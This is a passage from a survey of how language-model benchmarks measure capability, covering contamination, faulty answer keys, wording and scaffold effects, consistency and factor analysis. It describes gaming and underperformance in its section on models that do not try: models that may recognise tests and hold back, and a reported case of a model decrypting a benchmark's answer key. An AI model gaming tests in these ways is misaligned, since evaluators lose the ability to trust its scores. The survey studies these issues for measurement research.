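Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of current practice, *Measuring what Matters*. They searched for language model benchmarks in the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. GPT-4o mini helped narrow 2,189 candidates to 522. Then 29 experts checked these by hand, kept 445, and answered a set of questions about each.

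Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks came from real life could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead was real or due to chance. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. At least some of the items in 39% of the papers were chosen because they were easy to obtain.

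The last habit can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Problems from a competition that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and anything after 2024.

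Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the capability and say what it excludes, test it separately from other skills, and choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks. They should explain the drawbacks of any recycled data, prepare for items leaking into training data, and report uncertainty. They should also study the mistakes models make and argue explicitly that the test measures what they say it does.

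Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that its creators hoped would test "informal reasoning". The problems also require reading and arithmetic, so Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem needs, and letting models submit an expression for the marking program to calculate. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that using its results to support claims about logical reasoning needs a clearer argument.

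### Memorised items

Even well-chosen items tend to produce scores that are too high if the model saw them during training, a problem researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that the items may arrive in files copied from the benchmark, or in blog posts and worked solutions. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

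In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini 81%. New questions are therefore the most direct check for memorisation, provided they are as hard as the old ones.

Another check is whether a model can recite the test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, in which a model must fix a fault and pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. In some cases, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task, and Google's model needed only the task's identification number to do so.

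A model that recites an answer has seen it before, but the recitation doesn't show how much this raised the model's score. OpenAI's best evidence that seeing answers raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

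Corrections to an answer key offer another way to check for memorisation. Models that have memorised a wrong answer should keep giving it, so their scores on the corrected items should fall. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this test for benchmarks that ask which meaning a word has in a sentence.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination has worsened sharply and now extends to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

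### Guessable answers

Multiple choice also usually makes scores too high, because blind guessing among k options earns 1/k of the marks on average. The standard correction turns a score of p into (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), so that guessing gives 0 on average and perfect answers give 1.

This correction is often too small, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still rule out some of the options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered the same 150 questions about the news with and without five answer options. They scored 86.9% with the options and about 71% without. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the first figure only to 84%. The options also helped some models much more than others, adding about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o-mini.

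Evaluators can look for such shortcuts by removing material that a model is supposed to need. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) tested models on six video benchmarks, giving them the questions and answer options but not the videos. Accuracy stayed above chance on all six, by as much as 27.6 points. Removing the questions too lowered accuracy to roughly chance, so the models were mostly using the questions and options together. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a more extreme case, in which a simple decision tree scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without reading the questions.

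*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) warns that a model can do well from the answer options alone by legitimate methods as well as by cheating, and recommends reading the model's written reasoning to find out which it used.

An evaluator can reduce the benefit of eliminating wrong options without writing any new items. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) puts the options from several questions into one list and asks the model to match each question to its answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20, so the chance of guessing any one answer falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A model that recognises the right answer will still choose it, as long as no other option in the list also fits the question, but one that had picked the least implausible of four options may now choose the answer to another question. The drop in accuracy is an estimate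 of how much elimination had helped.

A multiple-choice score can be too low if the marking is too strict about format. In one of the runs without videos, a model scored 17.3% with a benchmark's own marking program and 50.8% when a more lenient program marked the same answers. The model had put the chosen letter in brackets in most of its answers, which the first program did not accept.

### Many easy steps in one item

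An item can be hard because it requires a difficult step or because it requires many easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an item that asks for ten simple additions and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each sum right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). With twenty sums, the figure is 54%. Each sum is still just as easy, so a chart that labels this score "arithmetic" understates the model's capability.

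The simplest check is to mark each step separately. If that isn't possible, an evaluator can vary the number of steps while keeping each one equally difficult. A fall in scores in line with the calculation above would suggest that small errors are accumulating. A steeper fall would suggest another difficulty, such as keeping track of earlier results.

Zhou and colleagues rate the length of an item on its own scale, based on how long a fully competent person would need. The ADeLe Team reports that this scale predicted very well whether models would succeed. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues consider two studies of whether language models can reason to be partly confounded by length. The evidence on length is thinner than for the other problems, because few studies have varied it on its own. Completing many easy steps without a mistake is also worth measuring as a separate capability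 for someone who wants a model to work unsupervised for hours.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key usually makes a good model's score too low, because the model loses marks for correct answers. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the faults were hidden tests that required details the task had never specified. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models could raise it only slightly by solving more tasks correctly.

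OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks inflate scores because their tests are so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. Even if those models had solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

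Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians, and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems.

Multiple-choice questions can hide errors in a benchmark's answer key. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) removed items with defective keys from a set of calculation problems. Accuracy rose by 6 to 18 points when models had to compute the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from a list. A model that calculates correctly but can't find its result among the options may pick the nearest one and be marked correct.

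Some items have no right answer. An audit of MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, found questions whose patient notes lacked the information needed to answer them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes changing the answer key for these questions to "not available", so that a model gets credit for not inventing a number.

Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers look for suspicious items first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged items using item response theory, which estimates each LLM's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of answers. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of the rest.

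Looking at the items that the best models fail is also a way to find wrong labels. Many benchmark makers create "hard" tests by keeping the items that current models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that, for image benchmarks, this selects for wrong labels as well as difficulty.

### Real tasks mix capabilities

One objection is that specificity is an artificial ideal. A lawyer's work combines reading, reasoning, remembering cases and writing, and a test that isolated one of these would not resemble that work. Very few existing items place a demand on only one scale, and Zhou and colleagues found so few that they did not rely on them to estimate abilities.

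A benchmark can be specific to one capability even if its items also require others. An optician's letter chart requires people to know the alphabet, but it is still a good test of eyesight because nearly everyone who takes it knows the alphabet well, so the line at which they start to fail depends on their eyes. For children who can't read, opticians use pictures. Similarly, the reading in a school mathematics problem distorts the scores little when all the models tested read far better than the problem requires, but it distorts them more when some models are small and read badly. The other demands only need to stay well below what the models can handle, which is why Zhou and colleagues ask for an average below 2 rather than an average of 0.

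When a realistic task places high demands on several capabilities, an evaluator can still learn about one of them by varying that demand and keeping the others the same. For example, an evaluator could ask a legal question with and without the relevant cases attached. The difference in scores would give some evidence about the model's knowledge of case law, even though both versions also require reading and reasoning.

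The objection holds for evaluations meant to predict success at a job. Capabilities may combine in ways that separate tests miss, so the best items are samples of the job itself, with its usual mixture of demands. Most benchmarks lack these too; fewer than 10% of those surveyed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. A good score on a realistic sample of legal work would be evidence of ability at legal work, so its axis on a chart should be labeled "legal work" rather than "reasoning".

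## How do right and wrong answers become an estimate of capability?

Even a benchmark with well-chosen items and a correct answer key produces only a list of right and wrong answers. To estimate a capability from that list, an evaluator needs some account of how the capability leads to the answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, call this a theory of capability and argue that every benchmark score presupposes one, though evaluators rarely state it.

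If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but useless for detecting the disease. Developers of detection programs know what the programs are for, so they count missed cases and false alarms instead. Evaluators of language models have no such agreement about what a high score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning should mean, so they tend to average the marks and leave readers to interpret the result.

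### The average is already a theory

Averaging marks follows classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. Its basic equation is:

observed score = true score + random error

The true score is the average a test-taker would get over infinitely many equivalent versions of the test. The score on any one version differs from the true score by some error. The errors average zero across versions and are unrelated to how good the test-taker is. For example, a model with a true score of 70% might get 67% on one version and 74% on the next, which are errors of −3 and +4 points.

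On this theory, a capability is expected performance on tests of a certain kind, and every item counts equally. The model in the earlier example, which scored 78% on a mostly easy benchmark and 42% on a mostly hard one, has a different true score for each benchmark, and both are correct.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory separates the test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the items. In its most common form,

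probability of a right answer = σ(a × θ − b)

where θ is the ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how strongly success on the item depends on the ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a model has ability 1 and all items have a = 1, its chance of success is σ(1), or 73%, on an item of difficulty 0 and σ(−1), or 27%, on an item of difficulty 2. The chance is exactly 50% at difficulty 1 and reaches 95% at difficulty −2.

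An evaluator works backwards through the formula, from the answers to the ability. A model that gets 73% of items right at difficulty 0 has an estimated ability of 1, while one that gets 73% right at difficulty 2 has an estimated ability of 3. The difficulties are usually unknown too, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that would make the observed answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero, so Jo and Wilson set the scale by assuming that abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A model's estimated ability therefore depends partly on which other models are in the analysis.

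Two models with the same score on the same test can get different ability estimates if a varies between items. Suppose a test has four items, two with a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. One model solves only the first two and another solves only the last two. Both score 50%, but the first gets the higher ability estimate because, in this statistical model, the estimate depends on the sum of a over the solved items, which is 4 for the first model and 1 for the second. If a were the same for all four items, the two models would get equal estimates, even if one had solved the two hardest items and the other the two easiest.

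Item response theory can also make tests much shorter. An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of solving it, and only about a fifth as informative when the chance is 95%. An adaptive test therefore keeps choosing items whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of the model's ability, as some computerised exams do for people.

### Skills, slips and guesses

A single ability number makes a poor profile. The formula can include several abilities, and factor analysis is one way to decide how many. Another family of theories, which psychologists call cognitive diagnostic models or skill-mastery models, starts from a list of named skills. The evaluator records which skills each item needs. For example, the problem 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. The analysis then estimates which skills each test-taker has mastered.

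These statistical models allow for slips and guesses. A slip is a wrong answer from a test-taker that has the necessary skills, and a guess is a right answer from one that lacks them. If an item has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 2%, an AI model with the skills has a 90% chance of answering it correctly, and one without them has a 2% chance.

When an item lists more than one skill, the evaluator must also decide whether the test-taker needs all of them (an AND rule) or any one of them (an OR rule). The AND rule fits 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. The OR rule fits an equation that can be solved either with algebra or by trying a few numbers. A model that is good at trying numbers but knows no algebra has a 2% chance of solving that equation under the AND rule and a 90% chance under the OR rule. An evaluator who used the AND rule for such equations would see the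 model solve most of them and wrongly conclude that it knows algebra.

Another variant, the Bayesian network, also models how skills depend on each other. Someone who can do long division can almost certainly subtract, so success at long division is evidence that they can subtract.

### The same answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight tasks. The tasks included finding a rhyme, identifying which of two remarks was sarcastic, and recommending a film similar to four others.

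Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one of the Qwen models had a lower estimated ability at sarcasm than at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, even though its accuracy was the same on both. The word items were harder for these models as a group, so the same accuracy on them gave a higher ability estimate. On a radial chart of accuracies, the two points would be the same distance from the centre, while on a chart of abilities, sarcasm would be closer to the centre.

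The skill models differed more seriously. In the first, Jo and Wilson assumed that recommending films required social reasoning, so poor recommendations lowered the estimate of a tested model's social reasoning. In the Bayesian network, they assumed that the task also required world knowledge. The estimates for social reasoning then rose markedly, although the answers were the same, because the network attributed many of the poor recommendations to not knowing the films.

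Both explanations are plausible, and more film questions would not show which is right. Questions about people's feelings in a short, self-contained story might show this, since they require social reasoning but little knowledge of cinema. Jo and Wilson present their skill maps as a demonstration, not as a finding about what these tasks require, and the models are far weaker than current ones. But the difficulty applies to any skill profile, however strong the model, because someone has to decide which items count towards which axis.

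### Shifts that do not average out

Psychologists developed these theories for people, and all of them treat whatever else affects an answer as random, such as a lapse of attention or a lucky guess. Jo and Wilson argue that language models violate this assumption. In classical test theory, they would write a model's mark on an item as:

mark = true score on the item + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + random error

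Here s is the shift caused by how the question is phrased, r is the shift caused by settings such as the temperature, and g is the shift caused by surroundings such as the developer's standing instructions. The dots stand for other possible influences.

The shifts are systematic because they recur whenever the conditions do. Suppose a model's true score is 70%, but the benchmark's wording suits it and adds 6 points. Running the benchmark a hundred times would reduce random error, but the average would still be close to 76%. New questions would not remove the extra 6 points either if the same people wrote them in the same style.

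For 70% to be the true score, the shifts must cancel out over some range of wordings. Jo and Wilson therefore treat capability as an average over the natural ways of asking a question. Nobody knows exactly what that range is, and most benchmarks include only one wording of each question. Jo and Wilson suggest generating at least three wordings, and acknowledge that the method of generating them is itself an assumption.

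### Wording

In Jo and Wilson's tests, the score on the original wording differed from the average over 20 wordings by as much as 15 points. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average on the original wording, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored above theirs. On a task about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original wording but had a lower average over the 20 wordings. The differences were smaller for GPT-4.1, at up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on hard science questions.

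*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with more striking results. One language model reworded problems from three benchmarks, and another discarded any rewording that changed the answer. Eight open models then attempted about 20 versions of each problem. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between the at-least-one and every-wording scores was 74.7 points.

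Small losses from each rewording can add up to a large gap, so the 75-point gap does not mean that rewriting a benchmark once would move its score that much. A model that independently lost 5% of its right answers under each rewording would get all 20 versions right only 36% of the time. The results for particular kinds of rewording are more useful. The models lost 48.9% of their right answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when the whitespace was changed. The kinds that did the most damage were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, which pure noise would not produce.

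It could have another cause, though, since no person checked the rewordings. Phi-4 replied to one of the broken-up problems that there was not enough information, which would be correct if the rewording had left out a measurement. Thakur and colleagues tried other models as checkers and judges, and the ranking of the eight models by fragility hardly changed, but the checkers might all miss the same errors.

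They also conclude that the best models depend most on wording. These models do lose the most points, partly because they have more to lose, but on GSM8K stronger models lose a smaller share of their right answers. Phi-4 kept about 41% of its right answers under every rewording, while the much weaker Mistral-7B kept about 6%. This fits *RoParQ* (2025), which found that larger models usually answer paraphrased questions more consistently, though gaps remain.

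The wording of multiple-choice options also affects a model's score, especially when the evaluator uses the probability the model assigns to each option rather than the answer it writes. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), offering alternative phrasings of only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points. Anyone who averages over wordings therefore has to reword the wrong options as well.

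Some apparent effects of wording are noise. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports tests of the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with various prompts and temperatures. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same implementation varied about as much. The prompt usually matters little for current reasoning models on simple question-and-answer benchmarks.

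### Reasoning effort

Most current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the evaluator or developer limits its length. To test how much this limit matters, the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

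| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

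If these gains are typical, a profile that used each benchmark's usual token limit would understate a model's ability in mathematics by about 12 points and in software engineering by almost nothing. The model could then appear weak in mathematics because its token limit was too low.

The gains should be discounted somewhat. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, so a larger limit also gave it more chances. In half the runs, the evaluators told the model whether each submission was right, which nobody can do for a question whose answer is unknown. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

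The effect also differs between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the newer ones were still improving at the largest token limits. A fixed limit can therefore hide part of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against tokens used and comparing models at the same point on it.

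The amount of reasoning could also be evidence of a model's capability. Some theories of human testing use response times, because a person who answers quickly and correctly is probably more fluent than one who takes ten minutes. But a language model's response time depends heavily on its hardware and how busy the server is. Jo and Wilson suggest counting reasoning tokens instead, at least for models that can decide how long to reason.

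### Tools and scaffolds

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The software around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, gives it tools such as a web browser and controls what it sees at each step and when it stops. Changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer.

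Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that a single model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds on a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold.

Small tests can exaggerate how much a scaffold affects a model's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved between 40% and 67% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. But when one Claude Sonnet 4.6 run was repeated with nothing changed, the score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. One scaffold was the worst for all three models, which suggests that the choice of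 scaffold does affect scores, but 15 tasks are too few to measure by how much.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that scaffolds sometimes matter little. Dan, Da and colleagues ran three open models with three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of the coding benchmark. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so their scores had little room to differ. Scaffolds may matter most when tasks are near the limit of what a model can do, which would also fit Starace's result. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its accuracy, with one scaffold using twice as many tokens per solved task as another.

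Whether these shifts matter depends on what someone wants to know. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how well their rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models when the scaffold could vary. A company choosing a complete product can therefore rely on these rankings much more than a researcher comparing the underlying models can.

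More tasks would barely help the researcher. Suppose the differences between models have a variance of 1, and the advantage some models get from particular scaffolds also has a variance of 1. With two scaffolds, the reliability of the models' ranking can't exceed 1 / (1 + ½), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Testing more scaffolds would raise it further. It would also make these estimates more precise, since nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each.

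The computer running a benchmark can also affect the result. Anthropic ran one agent benchmark with six different allocations of computing resources after noticing that a brief surge in memory use could shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark records such a run as a failed task, even though the model made no error.

### Models that do not try

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently, or fail to do its best for some other reason. The theories above do not hold in that case, because they all assume that the answers reflect what the model can do.

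The possibility that a model is holding back weakens low scores as evidence more than high ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has the skills for an item. A model with the skills slips and answers wrongly 10% of the time, and a model without them guesses correctly 2% of the time. A right answer then raises the probability that the model has the skills to 98%, and a wrong one lowers it to 9%. If the model might be holding back, so that it would answer wrongly half the time even with the skills, a right answer still raises the probability to 96%, but a wrong one lowers it only to 34%.

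A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, as long as the model had no other way to get the answers. Sometimes it does have one. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) recounts Anthropic's report of a web-search test in which Claude Opus 4.6 became suspicious of a question, worked out which benchmark it came from and decrypted the answer key. This was impressive, but it wasn't the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

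Because many things can lower a score, evaluators who want to know the limits of a model often use its best result. Epoch AI, for instance, takes each model's highest score across settings when it calculates its Capabilities Index. The best result is useful for judging whether a model could ever do something dangerous, but it can mislead someone who needs the model to do a routine job correctly every day.

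### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the second purpose. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 items that should be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The items form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every item.

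On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of items correctly. The consistency measure is the chance that a model answers all four items in a family correctly on all four tries, which is 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth, was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

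Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times, but this drop was small. Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time, so if its errors had been independent, it would have passed 59% of the families (0.968¹⁶). It passed 85.8% because its errors were concentrated on certain items, which it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from items that a model failed on all six runs.

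Many models often failed the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one version. Models failed 78 of the 108 runs on that version, but only 11 runs across the other three combined. Jo and Wilson describe this kind of systematic shift. An evaluator who had used only the hardest version would have concluded that most of these models couldn't do the task.

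Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they solve nearly every question family at least once. But one right answer in 16 tries across four questions is a generous standard, and short answers such as small numbers are sometimes easy to guess. When a model fails an item six times out of six, inability explains the result at least as well as inconsistency does.

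More reasoning helped with some tasks much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers overall. If the model cannot see that one key is lying on top of another, reasoning for longer may not help it count the keys. Refusals also counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its consistency from 63.0% to 67.4%.

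The 86% figure doesn't estimate how often models get everyday questions right, because Kelly and colleagues kept only items that at least one of their trial models had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after they had finished writing the items. The figure also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat the exam. People got 90.8% of the original items right on one try, without calculators or other tools.

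Other evidence suggests that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Kirgis describes research in which agents became much more accurate on GAIA while their overall consistency barely changed. He prefers to judge agents by the tasks they complete 80% of the time rather than 50%, because the chance of completing a chain of tasks falls with every step, as with the item made of ten additions. A profile should therefore state which success rate its values use.

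### The Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is right for every purpose. They propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with their results. On the card, evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure the tasks have (for example, whether items differ in difficulty or require several skills), and which influences they averaged over or held fixed. Where feasible, they also report whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

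A card for the reasoning axis of ATLAS, the long-input benchmark with the radar charts, might state that a higher value means a higher average score on one kind of graph puzzle, with longer inputs weighted more heavily and puzzles of the same length weighted equally. It would also list the wordings and reasoning settings, and report whether an item response analysis ranks the 26 models in the same order. Readers would then be less likely to mistake the axis for a measure of reasoning in general.

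Filling in the card doesn't establish which theory is true. In the film example, two honest, careful evaluators could fill it in and publish different values for social reasoning, but readers would see that they disagreed about the skill map. The richer theories also need more information, such as calibrated difficulties or a defensible list of the skills each item requires, and many evaluators have neither.

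Jo and Wilson discuss two objections to their position. One is that benchmarks are engineering tools. Developers need a quick, standard number to tell whether a change has helped, and an average is good enough if it rises when the product improves. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that it still involves assumptions about which differences matter, and that stating those assumptions need not slow anyone down. The objection is strongest when a developer compares two versions of one model under identical conditions. If wording and scaffold shift both scores equally, the shifts cancel in the difference and the developer can ignore them. The shifts often don't cancel between different models, as the rhyming task showed. A developer who publishes the number under the name of a capability is also no longer using it only as an engineering tool.

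The other objection is that evaluations should predict what happens in real use, such as accidents or satisfied customers, whether or not anyone can interpret the scores. Jo and Wilson agree that real use is the final test, but think a theory of capability helps people understand what a score predicts and why. A company that only wants to know whether a model will handle its refunds could reasonably skip the theory and test the model on a sample of them. But if the company then starts selling insurance, the refund score alone is little help in predicting how well the model will handle claims. Separate estimates of how well it reads policies and does arithmetic might be more useful.

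## How many capabilities do the scores of many models reveal?

In Jo and Wilson's film example, the estimate of a model's social reasoning depended on which skills the evaluator thought the task required. Factor analysis starts from the scores instead. The analyst collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and checks whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another. If they do, both benchmarks may depend on the same hidden influence, called a factor. The analyst then works out how many factors are needed to explain the scores across all the benchmarks. Psychologists have analyzed people's test scores this way since Charles Spearman's work in 1904.

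### From a table of scores to factors

Suppose four models take four benchmarks and get these percentages:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| Q | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| R | 45 | 55 | 25 | 35 |
| S | 35 | 25 | 55 | 45 |

P and Q average 80, while R and S average 40. P and R do better at the mathematical subjects, and Q and S do better at history and law.

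The analyst first computes the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Algebra correlates 0.90 with geometry, 0.62 with history and 0.52 with law. All the correlations are positive because P and Q mostly score higher than R and S on every benchmark, but similar subjects correlate more strongly.

Principal component analysis summarises such a table with as few numbers per model as possible. The analyst rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how much the scores differ between models. The four benchmarks then have a total variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible. Here it weights all four benchmarks equally, so it measures general strength, and it accounts for 3.05, or 76% of the total. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible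 while being uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the algebra and geometry scores minus the history and law scores, and it accounts for 0.76, or 19%. Small differences, such as P scoring ten points higher in algebra than in geometry, make up the last 5%.

A loading is the correlation between a benchmark and a component. Algebra has a loading of 0.87 on general strength and 0.44 on the contrast between subjects. Squaring a loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance that the component explains. For algebra, this is 76% for general strength and 19% for the contrast.

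Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that each score also has a part that no other benchmark shares:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + specific part

The variance specific to one benchmark might come from an odd answer format or a faulty answer key. In factor analysis, the factors have to explain only the rest, called common variance. As Kearns points out, principal component analysis amounts to the factor analysis equation with the specific part set to zero, so a benchmark's quirks can affect the components.

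A mathematics factor and a humanities factor would fit the four models' scores as well as general strength and a contrast between subjects do. Algebra would then have a loading of 0.93 on mathematics and 0.31 on humanities. Analysts call this change of axes rotation, and they often choose the rotation that gives each benchmark a high loading on only one or two factors. General strength accounts for 76% of the variance before this rotation, while mathematics and humanities account for 48% each after it. Whether one factor "dominates" can therefore depend on the rotation as well as on the models.

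### How many factors to keep

A table with twelve benchmarks has up to twelve components, and most of them are noise. Kaiser's rule is to keep the components with a variance above 1, since a smaller one explains less than a single benchmark does. In the example, the analyst would keep general strength and discard the contrast between subjects, even though that contrast moves every score by ten points.

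If R and S had scored 20 points higher on every benchmark, general strength and the contrast would each account for 1.78, and the analyst would keep both. The contrast would be no larger in points, but it would be easier to see because the models would differ less in general strength.

A stricter method, parallel analysis, compares the real table with random tables of the same size. The analyst keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random tables. This helps avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, but a real factor can fail the test if there are too few models.

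### The first results

The best argument for factor analysis is that its axes come from how models score, so the results can contradict the labels that test authors chose. In an early example, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that BBQ, the test of social bias, belonged with mathematics problems and logical puzzles. Desai and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about BBQ by comparing rankings.

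Burnell and colleagues kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, a trade-off that an overall average would have hidden. If three factors explain most of the results, evaluators may not need to run all 27 tasks.

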